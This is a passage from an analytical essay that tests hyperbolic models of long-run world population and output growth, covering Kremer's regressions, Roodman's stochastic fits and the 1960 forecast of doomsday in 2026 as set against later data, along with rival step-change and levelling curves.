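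| All intervals count equally | 1.43 (0.12) | 0.91 (0.10) |

The usual summary of this work is that B is near 1, and the first figure supports that. Kremer told readers to take the estimates with "a grain of salt" because a wide range of exponents fitted the data almost equally well. The range from 0.91 to 1.43 is wider than any one of his standard errors would suggest.

### Checking the errors

Kremer checked his regression more carefully than most people who have fitted such curves. Two unrelated series can seem related if both drift upwards, but the regression errors then drift too. He tested for drifting errors and rejected them at the 1% level, though only just, with a statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23.

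Kremer also checked whether each error was correlated with the one before. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when they are uncorrelated, was 0.84 in the weighted regression. Errors of the same sign therefore tended to come in runs, as they do when a curve has the wrong shape. Kremer suspected that the relationship changed around 200 BCE, and the statistic rose to 1.73 when he used only the years from 200 BCE to 1960. The results of formal tests for a break at 200 BCE depended on the weighting. He found a break at 1800 only when he ended the data in 1960.

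Random errors in the population figures work against Kremer's conclusion. If the figure for some year is too low, growth afterwards looks too fast, so a small population appears alongside rapid growth. Kremer worried more that McEvedy and Jones might have had a theory in mind when they made their estimates, but he thought their theory was one of bursts and plateaus, which would also count against his conclusion. However, their low figure for 1 CE, which they defended because it suited a rising curve, favors his conclusion.

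The spacing of the data matters too. When Kremer used only intervals of about 200 years, the slope doubled to 1.11. He explained that under his theory the growth rate rises during each interval, so average growth over two centuries is well above the rate at the start. He saw that the uneven intervals called for a better method, and that random shocks would complicate it further.

### Why a curve needs a theory of its errors

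Suppose someone claims that world population has followed an S-shaped curve that flattened out in 1950. Population has roughly tripled since then, so the claim is plainly wrong. But written as

population = S-curve + error

with no restriction on the error, it fits perfectly. The error for 2019 is simply five billion people. An exponential, a hyperbola or a staircase would fit just as well, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses.

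The equation can be tested once the modeller specifies how the errors should behave. The usual assumptions are that they average zero, come from a single probability distribution and are independent. The S-curve fails under these assumptions because every error after 1950 is positive and larger than the one before. Specifying the distribution also lets the modeller calculate how probable the actual data would be under each curve, and the curve that makes the data more probable fits better.

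Much of the literature on hyperbolic growth skips this step. Researchers such as Johansen and Sornette solved the growth equation to get size as a function of time, then fitted the resulting curve to the totals. Roodman observes that such papers do not describe their methods precisely and apparently give no standard errors. Fitting totals against time also makes a single shock show up as a long run of errors, because a plague that kills a third of a population leaves it below the curve for generations.

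Kremer avoided this by predicting growth over each interval from the population at its start, so after a plague the next prediction begins with the survivors. Roodman kept this feature but objected that the regression adds a single error to each interval, whether it lasts ten years or a thousand. Shocks happen all the time, and in a hyperbolic economy an early shock changes later growth.

If an economy with B = 1 grows at 10% a year when its size is 100, it grows at 11% at size 110 and 12% at size 120. Luck in the first year could leave three copies of this economy at those three sizes. After eight more years without shocks, their sizes would be 500, 917 and 3,000. The unlucky copy would be 417 below the middle one, and the lucky copy 2,083 above it. Errors over a long interval should therefore be lopsided, with a few very large outcomes on the high side. A regression that adds a symmetrical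 error at the end of each interval does not account for this.

### Roodman's model

Roodman instead builds the randomness into every instant. His model starts from the hyperbolic equation and adds two terms:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is the familiar one, in which growth depends on the economy's size. The second, δ, is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the loss of knowledge or the wearing out of tools. In his preferred estimate it is too close to zero to matter much. The shocks arrive continuously and independently, and their typical size is σ·y^(B/2), where σ is a constant that he estimates from the data. In full, as a stochastic differential equation, the model is

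dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where dW stands for a random step over an instant dt.

The formula for the shocks looks odd because Roodman chose it to make the mathematics solvable. With these shocks, y^(−B), which is proportional to the reciprocal of the growth rate in the simple hyperbolic equation, follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951 and that was later used in finance. An explosion occurs when y^(−B) reaches zero. Feller's solution gives the exact probability of any future GWP from any starting value over any length of time, so the same four parameters apply whether two observations are ten or 5,000 years apart.

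Roodman then estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood. He calculates how probable each recorded value is, given the one before, and searches for the parameters that make the combined probability of the whole series as high as possible. For example, GWP was $120 billion in 1000. At that size, the preferred parameters imply growth of about 0.2% a year, which would take GWP to just under $150 billion by 1100, with a typical error of about 17% either way. The series has $164 billion for 1100, which is within that range.

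Roodman gives less certain observations less weight, using the formula 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is HYDE's proportional error range. The weight is one-third for 10,000 BCE (where h = 1), 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and practically 1 today. The h² is doubled because growth between two dates contains the errors in both figures, which Roodman assumes are independent.

To compare his method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated histories from his own model and applied both methods to each. The estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. This measures how much precision Kremer's method loses if Roodman's model is right, but it isn't evidence for the model, since the model generated all the histories.

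### Four versions of the data

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They start in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they include either every year or only every tenth year plus 2019. The paper is dated June 2020, although a preprint archive put it online in May 2026. Its data end in 2019, so the estimates don't reflect the pandemic or the AI boom that followed.

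The last column, calculated from his published parameters, gives the growth rate that each fitted equation implies for an economy the size of 2019's.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error, years) | Implied growth in 2019 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 4.9 |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 8.5 |
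| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 4.4 |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 7.1 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids treating the time before and after the evolution of language as one process and leaves out figures that are close to pure conjecture.

Fitted to the longer series with annual modern data and started from the GWP of 1 million BCE, the model gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. Of 99 simulated histories, one exploded and the rest decayed. We might be living in one of the rare histories that took off, since nobody would be around to study the others. Roodman thinks the model could also be too unstable to reproduce a million years of near-stagnation, which seems more likely.

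Histories simulated from 10,000 BCE with the preferred estimates look much more like the real one, but the timing of the explosion still varies by thousands of years. Among 20 that Roodman plotted, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. The 2047 date comes from simulations that start from the actual GWP of 2019.

The last column shows why the forecast date of 2047 is so much earlier than the simple formula suggests, which gives 61 years for an economy growing at 3%. The economy actually grew by 2.9% in 2019, but the preferred equation implies growth of about 7% for an economy of that size. The forecast starts from the growth rate on the curve, not the observed rate. All four versions have this problem, and it is worst in the two with the earliest dates.

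### Why annual data lower B

Using annual data after 1950, instead of one value per decade, lowers B by about 0.12, whichever starting date Roodman uses. In the series starting in 10,000 BCE, it also moves the projected explosion 26 years later.

He attributes this to the business cycle. In annual data, growth tends to be fast after a recession, when output is below its trend, and slow after a boom, when output is above it. In the hyperbolic equation, by contrast, a bigger economy grows faster, so these short-term swings lower the estimate of B. Taking one observation every ten years removes most of them.

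Another likely reason is that B controls both the trend and the size of the shocks, which grow with y^(B/2). With the preferred parameters, the typical annual shock to an economy of 2019's size is about ten percentage points. Yet in Roodman's own series, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Seventy calm years are strong evidence that shocks to a large economy are small, and lowering B is one way to fit them. In the version with annual data, the typical shock is less than five points. Roodman acknowledges that tying the shocks to the trend in this way may misstate how random economic history was.

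The preferred estimate still depends on using observations spaced ten years apart. There is a good case for that spacing if the question is about centuries, but a correct model of this type should not need the choice, because building randomness into every instant was supposed to make the spacing irrelevant.

### Changing the ancient figures

To test how much errors in the ancient data could matter, Roodman shifted the whole series down and then up, by amounts that depend on HYDE's error ranges. The upward version multiplies GWP by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in 1 CE and 1.3 in 1700, and barely changes it today. The downward version divides GWP by the same factors.

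| Version of the series | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient values lower | 0.492 | 2050 |
| As estimated | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Ancient values higher | 0.616 | 2043 |

A smaller ancient economy lowers B because about the same rise in the growth rate is spread over a larger rise in size. The date hardly changes because it depends mostly on the recent end of the curve.

These changes are large, so the results are reassuring about the general level of ancient output. They are less reassuring about its path, because multiplying the figures for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE by similar amounts barely changes the growth between them. The population figure for 1 CE may be too low while the figures before and after it are roughly right, and moving all the ancient figures in the same direction doesn't test for that.

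Replacing the series with DeLong's is a tougher check, because DeLong inferred ancient incomes differently. DeLong's data end in 2000, so Roodman first ended his own series there too, which gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion date of 2031. With DeLong's figures, B was 0.517 and the median date was 2022. That year has passed without an explosion, although half of the simulated histories exploded later. The two series share most of their population figures, so the comparison mainly tests the income estimates.

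### Population, income per person and France

Roodman also fitted the model to three other series, all from 10,000 BCE with ten-yearly data after 1950.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion date, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

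Population gives almost the same exponent as GWP, as expected, since population growth accounts for most GWP growth before modern times. The later date reflects the fall in birth rates. The exponent is about half of Kremer's 1.03, though Roodman and Kremer both took most of their early figures from McEvedy and Jones. Some of the gap must come from the different periods they covered, because Roodman left out the years before 10,000 BCE and included three more decades of slowing population growth. Kremer's finding that B is near 1 therefore depends on the method and sample, and is not yet an established fact about population history.

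The fits for income per person are much worse. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries, and only a high exponent can produce a turn that sharp. But when Roodman started simulations in 10,000 BCE with these estimates, income in the median simulation exploded by about 6600 BCE. A single equation of this kind cannot easily reproduce both the long flat period and the steep rise.

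The French series, used as a proxy for the frontier economy, has only 21 observations and provides far weaker evidence against plain exponential growth than the GWP series does. The estimated explosion date is 2065, but its standard error is 43 years, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

Roodman had warned that the hyperbolic model suits income per person less well than total output. A society can invest part of its total output in producing more output, but income per person is output divided by population, so explaining it requires a model of both.

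### What the standard errors leave out

Roodman gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of 2047 for the median explosion date, given the model and the data. Even if the median were exactly 2047, half of the simulated histories would explode later.

The range also does not include uncertainty about which sample to use. The four versions of the GWP data give median dates from 2041 to 2073, a spread of 32 years, which is as wide as the whole confidence range for the preferred version. Their estimates of B differ by up to 0.20, about four times the standard error of 0.05. Roodman publishes all four, but quoting only "0.55, plus or minus 0.05" understates the uncertainty in the exponent.

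Errors that several observations share are harder to allow for. The preferred fit predicts 35 observations, 23 of them from 1700 or earlier, and its standard error is calculated as if each were a separate piece of evidence, which many are not. McEvedy and Jones's regular doublings between 4000 and 1000 BCE, for example, look like one rule of thumb used three times, and Roodman's rule for filling in early incomes affects most of the dates before 1500. If ten numbers come from one person's guess, they will agree however wrong the guess was, and a standard error that treats their errors as independent will be too small. Giving old observations a third of the normal weight reduces their influence but doesn't correct for shared errors. The true margin on B is therefore wider than 0.05, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how the original figures were produced.

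The largest omission from Roodman's ranges is the possibility that the equation is wrong. He says in a note that they cover the randomness of history and the imprecision of the parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. The fit assumes that one value of B held for both the first farmers and the economy of 2019. It also gives a chance of about one in 10^69 that the economy never explodes, a figure that is meaningful only to someone certain of the equation. For someone with even a 1% doubt about it, the chance of no explosion is 1% of whatever the alternatives imply, which is bound to be vastly higher.

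Roodman tested one alternative, a single constant growth rate with random shocks for the entire period, and decisively rejected it in all four samples. Hardly anyone defends that hypothesis, and the difference between growth of 0.03% a year in antiquity and 3% today rules it out without much need for statistics. Roodman did not test the step-change hypothesis.

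## Checking the curve against later data and rival curves

A curve that fits past data should also be tested on data that weren't used to fit it and compared with other curves fitted to the same data. Hyperbolic curves have predicted later data poorly, for population since the mid-1970s and for GWP since about 1980. It is unsettled whether they fit the older data better than rival curves do, largely because the figures from before 1500 are too poor to tell.

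### The forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted their hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, running from about the time of Christ to 1958. Their curve is

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

so halving the time left roughly doubles the population. In terms of the scale exponent, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The curve typically missed their 24 estimates by about 7%, and they gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

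They also argued that the date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This only compares one hyperbolic forecast with another. It doesn't show that the forecasts were right, because nobody had yet seen what would happen near the date.

The table compares the curve with what happened. The population figures up to 2019 are from Roodman's series, and the latest is from TVovermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

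| Year | Actual population (billions) | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual growth to the next row (% a year) | Growth on the curve to the next row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.28 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1990 | 5.27 | 5.03 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2000 | 6.08 | 6.88 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 2010 | 6.87 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
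| 2019 | 7.62 | 23.2 | – | – |
| October 2026 | 8.3 | 1,700 | – | – |

With five weeks to go, the curve has reached 1.7 trillion people, about 200 times the actual number.

The forecast seemed to hold up for three decades. Umpleby, who keeps an archive of the debate, lists a 1975 article in *Science* on whether doomsday was on target and another from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind in about 1993.

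Population growth peaked in 1968 and dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, nearly twenty years before the total fell below the curve. The 1987 headline was right about the total, but population was then growing at 1.7% a year, and the curve required 2.5%. A total can stay above the curve for a long time because of growth decades earlier, so the growth rate is the better first check for hyperbolic growth.

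According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would follow the curve to infinity in 66 years. He used the equation to draw attention to population control. He and his colleagues wrote that keeping the population constant would require a birth rate about half that of 1960, and IBTimes UK reports that the global rate is now slightly below half the 1960 level.

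Even if birth rates had not fallen, human biology would have stopped population from following the hyperbola early this century. At 8% a year, a population grows nearly sevenfold in 25 years, which would require about fourteen surviving children per woman.

### Roodman's tests on world output

Roodman checked his GWP model in two ways. In one, he uses each observation to calculate the range of values the fitted model allows for the next, then records the actual value's percentile in that range. A value at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of what the model would produce. If the model is right, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high percentile should be no more likely after a high one than after a low one.

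His preferred version passes the check for even spread (p = 0.49), but he suspects it does so only because 35 observations are too few to show a problem. It fails the check for independence (p = 0.007): a correct model would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in a hundred. The other three versions also fail the independence check, and the two with annual data after 1950 fail both.

The percentiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at every observation from 1960 to 2019. Seven independent values would come out in descending order by chance once in 5,040 tries. A pattern noticed only after looking at the results is weaker evidence, but this one would still count as evidence after a large discount.

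Roodman also reports that GWP since 10,000 BCE has mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories. This is limited evidence for the model, because the simulated histories explode at dates thousands of years apart, which makes the middle of the range wide, and because he had chosen the parameters to fit that same GWP history.

Roodman's other check is closer to real forecasting. For each date, he refitted the model using only earlier observations and measured how unusual the next observation was. The earliest fits often failed for lack of data, but they became stable from about 1500. The contrast was stronger than before, with observations high relative to the model's predictions during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and low since 1960. The early surprise was not enormous, since Roodman says in his comment on Garfinkel's essay that, under the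 model fitted to data up to 1700, GWP had about a one in ten chance of being as high as it was in 1820. The case against the model rests on the run of misses in the same direction rather than on any single miss.

His published coefficients show how large the recent miss is. For the full series from 1 million BCE, with annual modern data, the equation for an economy of 2019's size is

growth rate = 0.000149 × 73,640^0.518

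The power comes to about 332, which gives predicted growth of 4.9% a year, compared with actual growth of 2.9%. Repeating the calculation for the average size of the economy in each decade shows when the gap opened.

| Period | Actual GWP growth (% a year) | Preferred fit (% a year) | Full-series fit (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1960–70 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1970–80 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
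| 1980–90 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 2000–10 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2010–19 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

With these final coefficients, growth in the post-war boom was well above the curve. It fell below the preferred fit after 1980. It was slightly below the full-series fit in the 1990s, level with it in the 2000s and clearly below it after 2010. Both fits are most clearly wrong about the direction of change. In both, growth rises every decade and more than triples over the whole period, but actual growth was lower at the end than at the beginning.

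The preferred model allows for such large annual shocks that a single year of data can provide little evidence for or against it. Evidence against the model would require decades of steady growth.

Roodman's data end in 2019, so growth since then provides a small additional test of his curve on data it was not fitted to. Because the economy is larger now than in 2019, his preferred equation implies growth of more than 7% a year, whereas the IMF projects 3.1% for 2026.

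### Did the law fail, or did its cause disappear?

The shortfall may mean that the equation was never a law. In that case, growth happened to be higher when the economy was larger because a few unrelated things went well late in history, and size itself doesn't make growth speed up.

The other reading is that the law held while more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people, then failed when falling birth rates broke this loop. Scott Alexander takes this view in his 2019 blog post "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". He adds that AI might revive the old pattern by doing research itself, so that more money would mean more researchers.

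The timing gives this second account some support, because population growth departed from its curve while fertility was falling. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

Slower population growth explains the GWP shortfall less neatly. In the 2010s, GWP growth was three percentage points below the preferred curve, but population growth had fallen by only about one point from its 1968 peak. For the explanation to work, the other two points have to come from the lost ideas of people who were never born and from the absence of the further rise in population growth that a hyperbola requires. Roodman also points out that population growth in the United States dropped from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year throughout. If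 slower population growth reduces the supply of ideas, growth in income per person should have slowed too. One possible answer is that the United States uses ideas from everywhere and has put a growing share of its people into research, but this complicates the account.

The two readings lead to different predictions about AI. If the equation was never a law, a large population of artificial researchers gives no particular reason to expect faster growth. If the cause disappeared, growth should stay flat or slow along with the human population, then speed up once machines can replace people in production and research. Human numbers alone probably won't revive growth. The United Nations expects world population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

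Until machines can replace people that widely, both readings predict roughly the steady growth of recent decades, so another twenty years of 3% growth without such machines would not show which is right.

The demographic explanation may well be true, but the forecast still failed. The original equation allowed only one outcome, that growth would keep rising. With the demographic exception added, growth can rise, stay level or fall, depending on what happens to births, so seeing any one of these outcomes is weaker evidence for the theory.

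The date of the exception is also flexible. Davidson says the loop broke in about 1880 in the leading countries, but world population growth didn't peak until 1968, and the 1960 curve tracked world population for several years after that. An explanation that can start anywhere in a ninety-year period is easy to fit to a failed prediction.

Von Foerster and his colleagues deserve partial credit because they said in advance that lower birth rates would stop the curve, but in 1960 they saw no sign that people were lowering them. To deserve more credit, the demographic explanation must also predict something that researchers can check separately, such as faster innovation in larger populations.

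### Curves that level off

A good fit to the past is also weak evidence if a curve with a different ending fits just as well. On a simple hyperbola, the yearly increase in population is a constant divided by the square of the years left. Adding a fixed number to the bottom of that fraction changes the ending completely:

yearly increase = 180 billion / ((2000 − year)² + 45²)

In 1500, the squared gap is 250,000 and the added term is only about 2,000, so the added term has little effect. In 2000, the gap is zero and only the added term remains, so the yearly increase peaks instead of growing without limit. The population eventually levels off at 12.6 billion. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a curve of this shape in the 1990s.

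| Year | Actual population (billions) | 1960 hyperbola (billions) | Levelling curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1820 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1900 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.69 |
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 3.38 |
| 2000 | 6.08 | 6.88 | 6.28 |
| 2019 | 7.62 | 23.2 | 7.88 |

The constants 2000 and 45 were chosen with hindsight, so the close match after 1960 is unsurprising, and the 12.6 billion figure is not a reliable forecast. The top half of the table matters more. The two curves fit about equally well up to 1900, so nobody living then could have used the population record to tell whether population was heading toward infinity or a ceiling.

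Other adjustments also work. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, moves the explosion to about 2100 and still gets what it calls "a reasonably nice fit", judged by eye. A companion post, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a resource limit of the kind the mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century and gets another reasonable-looking curve. These standards are loose, but those in much of the literature on hyperbolic growth are hardly stricter.

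The same goes for GWP. Ancient and medieval data can help show that growth accelerated, but whether the acceleration continues depends on a term that may have been too small to notice until recently.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models world output as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate, instead of as a single accelerating curve. The fastest-growing economy starts out too small to notice. If it doubles every 15 years and begins at a thousandth of the size of a nearly static economy, it catches up in about 150 years and then sets the overall growth rate. The overall growth rate therefore stays level for a long time, rises during the changeover and levels off again.

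He fitted two versions to DeLong's series, with different figures for the years before 10,000 BCE. One is a plain sum. The other combines an old economy x and a new one y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how abrupt the changeover is. At a = 1 this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero stretches it out over centuries.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, blended version |
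|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The plain sum needs a fourth mode that Hanson finds hard to interpret. It seems to be needed only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a sum of two modes allows. Hanson prefers the blended version, which doesn't need the fourth mode. In that version, he estimates *a* at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the switch to industry he gets 0.094, which implies that industry and the older economy helped each other grow and that the transition was very slow.

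The average error is 1.8% for Hanson's plain sum and 1.7% for his blended version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's versions have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three. Adding parameters improves the fit, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra ones.

One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the logarithm of the number of observations. With Hanson's 54 data points, the penalty for five extra parameters is about 20 points, while the drop in average error improves the score by roughly 185. That calculation treats the errors as independent, which they aren't, since Hanson attributes most of them to waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. But even if the series contained only ten independent observations, the improvement would be about 34 points and the penalty about 12.

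So this particular hyperbola still loses, even with a penalty for extra parameters. But the comparison has another weakness. Hanson fitted totals against time over two million years, whereas Roodman's method predicts each value from the one before, and his preferred series starts with farming. A hyperbola fitted that way might lose by much less, or not at all.

Like Roodman's, Hanson's curves overestimate later growth. In the blended version, industry catches up with the older economy in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, 11% and 0.1%, or about 5.5%. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%, or about 3.6% after adding the 0.7 percentage points that DeLong's adjustment for new goods contributes to the series Hanson used. The plain-sum version comes closer, with steady growth of 4.6%. Both versions probably give too much weight to the post-war boom, which was a large part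 of the recent data in 2000.

### The dispute over steps

The step-change hypothesis that Garfinkel defends is broader than Hanson's model. Growth within each era may have been exponential, or it may have slowed until a breakthrough revived it. In the version he finds most likely, growth in each era fluctuated below a rough ceiling, and each transition raised that ceiling. He thinks hunting, farming and industrial societies differed too much for one equation to cover all three. Farming economies, for example, ran on plants and muscle and had hardly any organised research.

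Garfinkel's essay led to a long exchange with Christiano and Roodman, partly about what he had refuted. He had mostly tested whether B equals 1, and Roodman objected that rejecting 1 leaves open whether B is above 0. When Garfinkel fitted B to population data up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which is plain exponential growth, lies well inside that range, but so do values that would give substantial acceleration. He added that the data were too unreliable for the result to mean much either way.

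Christiano preferred a cruder test that relies on fewer dates. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. McEvedy and Jones's figures give a factor of about 42, so growth must have sped up. But this argument also depends on the doubtful estimate for 1 CE. If population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is not far from 42 given how little anyone knows about the population in 10,000 BCE.

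Christiano made a different argument about extra parameters. Three-step histories can have many different dates and growth rates, and whatever probability one gives to the whole family has to be shared among them. The best-fitting history therefore starts with a much lower probability than a particular curve from a simpler family. He did not claim that three-step histories are unlikely in general. Garfinkel accepted the logic but gave it less weight. He thought that what historians know about farming and industrial economies counted for at least as much as the preference for a simple equation.

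They also disagreed about whether the steps are real. A smooth process with random shocks will have some periods of fast growth, and historians may just have labelled these periods revolutions. Christiano accepts that the start of farming could be a true break, because the food people grow can suddenly overtake the food they find. He thinks the Industrial Revolution has too many proposed explanations. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which pre-industrial economies were different, and Christiano replied that seven separate causes changing at different times would produce smooth change overall. They would have to change together to produce a step, and that coincidence would need its own explanation.

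Garfinkel answered that we can know that things changed together without knowing why. He also pointed to accounts that link the changes. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel admitted that such accounts never quite satisfy him.

If the revolutions were just noise around a smooth trend, the errors in Roodman's model should be independent, and they are not. He concluded that, within his model, the revolutions were not just noise, and that growth may be best seen as episodic. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are behind us.

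That is a considerable concession from the person who built the leading hyperbolic model, but it does not prove that the steps were real. His test rejects a smooth trend with shocks that are independent from one moment to the next. If shocks instead raised growth for a century at a time, a smooth trend would also produce a long run of high values followed by a long run of low ones.

Roodman objects that nobody has stated the step-change view precisely enough to test it in the same way. Neither Hanson nor Garfinkel says how the errors around the steps should behave, so we can't calculate how probable the data are under their view and compare that with the hyperbola. Roodman also knows of no simple set of equations that produces steps unless someone builds them in. Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regression as showing only the well-known fact that population growth had risen. Roodman thought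 this unfair because Kremer had at least examined the errors in his regression.

### What a few steps can say about the next one

The step-change hypothesis allows for further steps. An observer in 1600 who knew about the switch to farming and the thousands of years of slow growth that followed would have found no reason in the growth figures to expect industrialization.

Hanson suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. On that view, we should see long stretches of steady growth before another step as well as after the final one. The fast new sector would exist for some time before it showed up in economy-wide figures. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and a year or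 two later it adds ten.

Predicting the next step from the earlier ones is much harder. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble those before it. In the blended version, each new mode doubled 150 to 240 times as fast as the last, so the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier speed-up he uses. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

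The plain sum, fitted to the same data, gives estimates from about two and a half weeks to four years. The two formulas fit almost equally well, so the choice between them affects the estimate more than the data do.

The precision also depends on data from outside the human economy. Only two of the three speed-ups were economic changes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. For the other, Hanson compares the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. If the speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution, a standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about half a week to seven weeks with all three. With only the two economic ones, it runs from under two hours to seven years. Seven years would be slightly slower than the industrial mode, so two transitions aren't enough to show that the next mode would be faster.

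The predicted dates for the next transition are no better. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as an earlier mode did, the blended version puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. The plain sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066 based on the economic modes, and 2162 based on brain growth. Three of these six dates had passed before Hanson published the revision, and there was no sign of a new mode.

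Christiano draws only a loose rule from the historical record: growth has some real chance of accelerating each time the economy doubles, and decades of stagnation should lower the estimate of that chance. He sums up the implication for the near future as "maybe, maybe not". This is still a different starting point from assuming that growth will stay at 3%, and it makes the forecast depend mostly on evidence about what AI can do.

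## Testing the proposed cause: do larger populations innovate faster?

Population and its growth rate could have risen together because something else drove both, so a curve that fits world totals does not prove that the loop between people and ideas caused the acceleration. Researchers can test for that loop without relying on the curve.

### Kremer's model

Kremer wrote the loop down as a short model. Output depends on technology and people, while the amount of land is fixed:

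output = A × p^(1−k)

Here A is the level of technology, p is population and k is land's share of output, roughly what landlords would collect as rent. Because land is fixed, doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate of k, since landlords who took a share of the crop usually got less than half. Income per person is output divided by p, or A/p^k.

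Population then adjusts until income returns to subsistence, as in any Malthusian economy. If A/p^k stays constant and k is one-third, each 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

Finally, each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, so technology grows in proportion to population:

growth rate of A = c × p

where c is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/k times as fast as technology,

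growth rate of p = (c/k) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent B of 1.

The model doesn't predict that populous countries will be more advanced than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer noted that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use the inventions of at least as many people. To explain why India and China had large populations but little research, he let research productivity rise with income. Even then, with k at one-third, extra people would reduce the total flow of ideas only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

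### Regions cut off by the sea

A fair test needs populations that couldn't copy one another. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more people and should have developed technology faster.

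In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and, on the account Kremer used, they couldn't make fire. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

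The regions therefore rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

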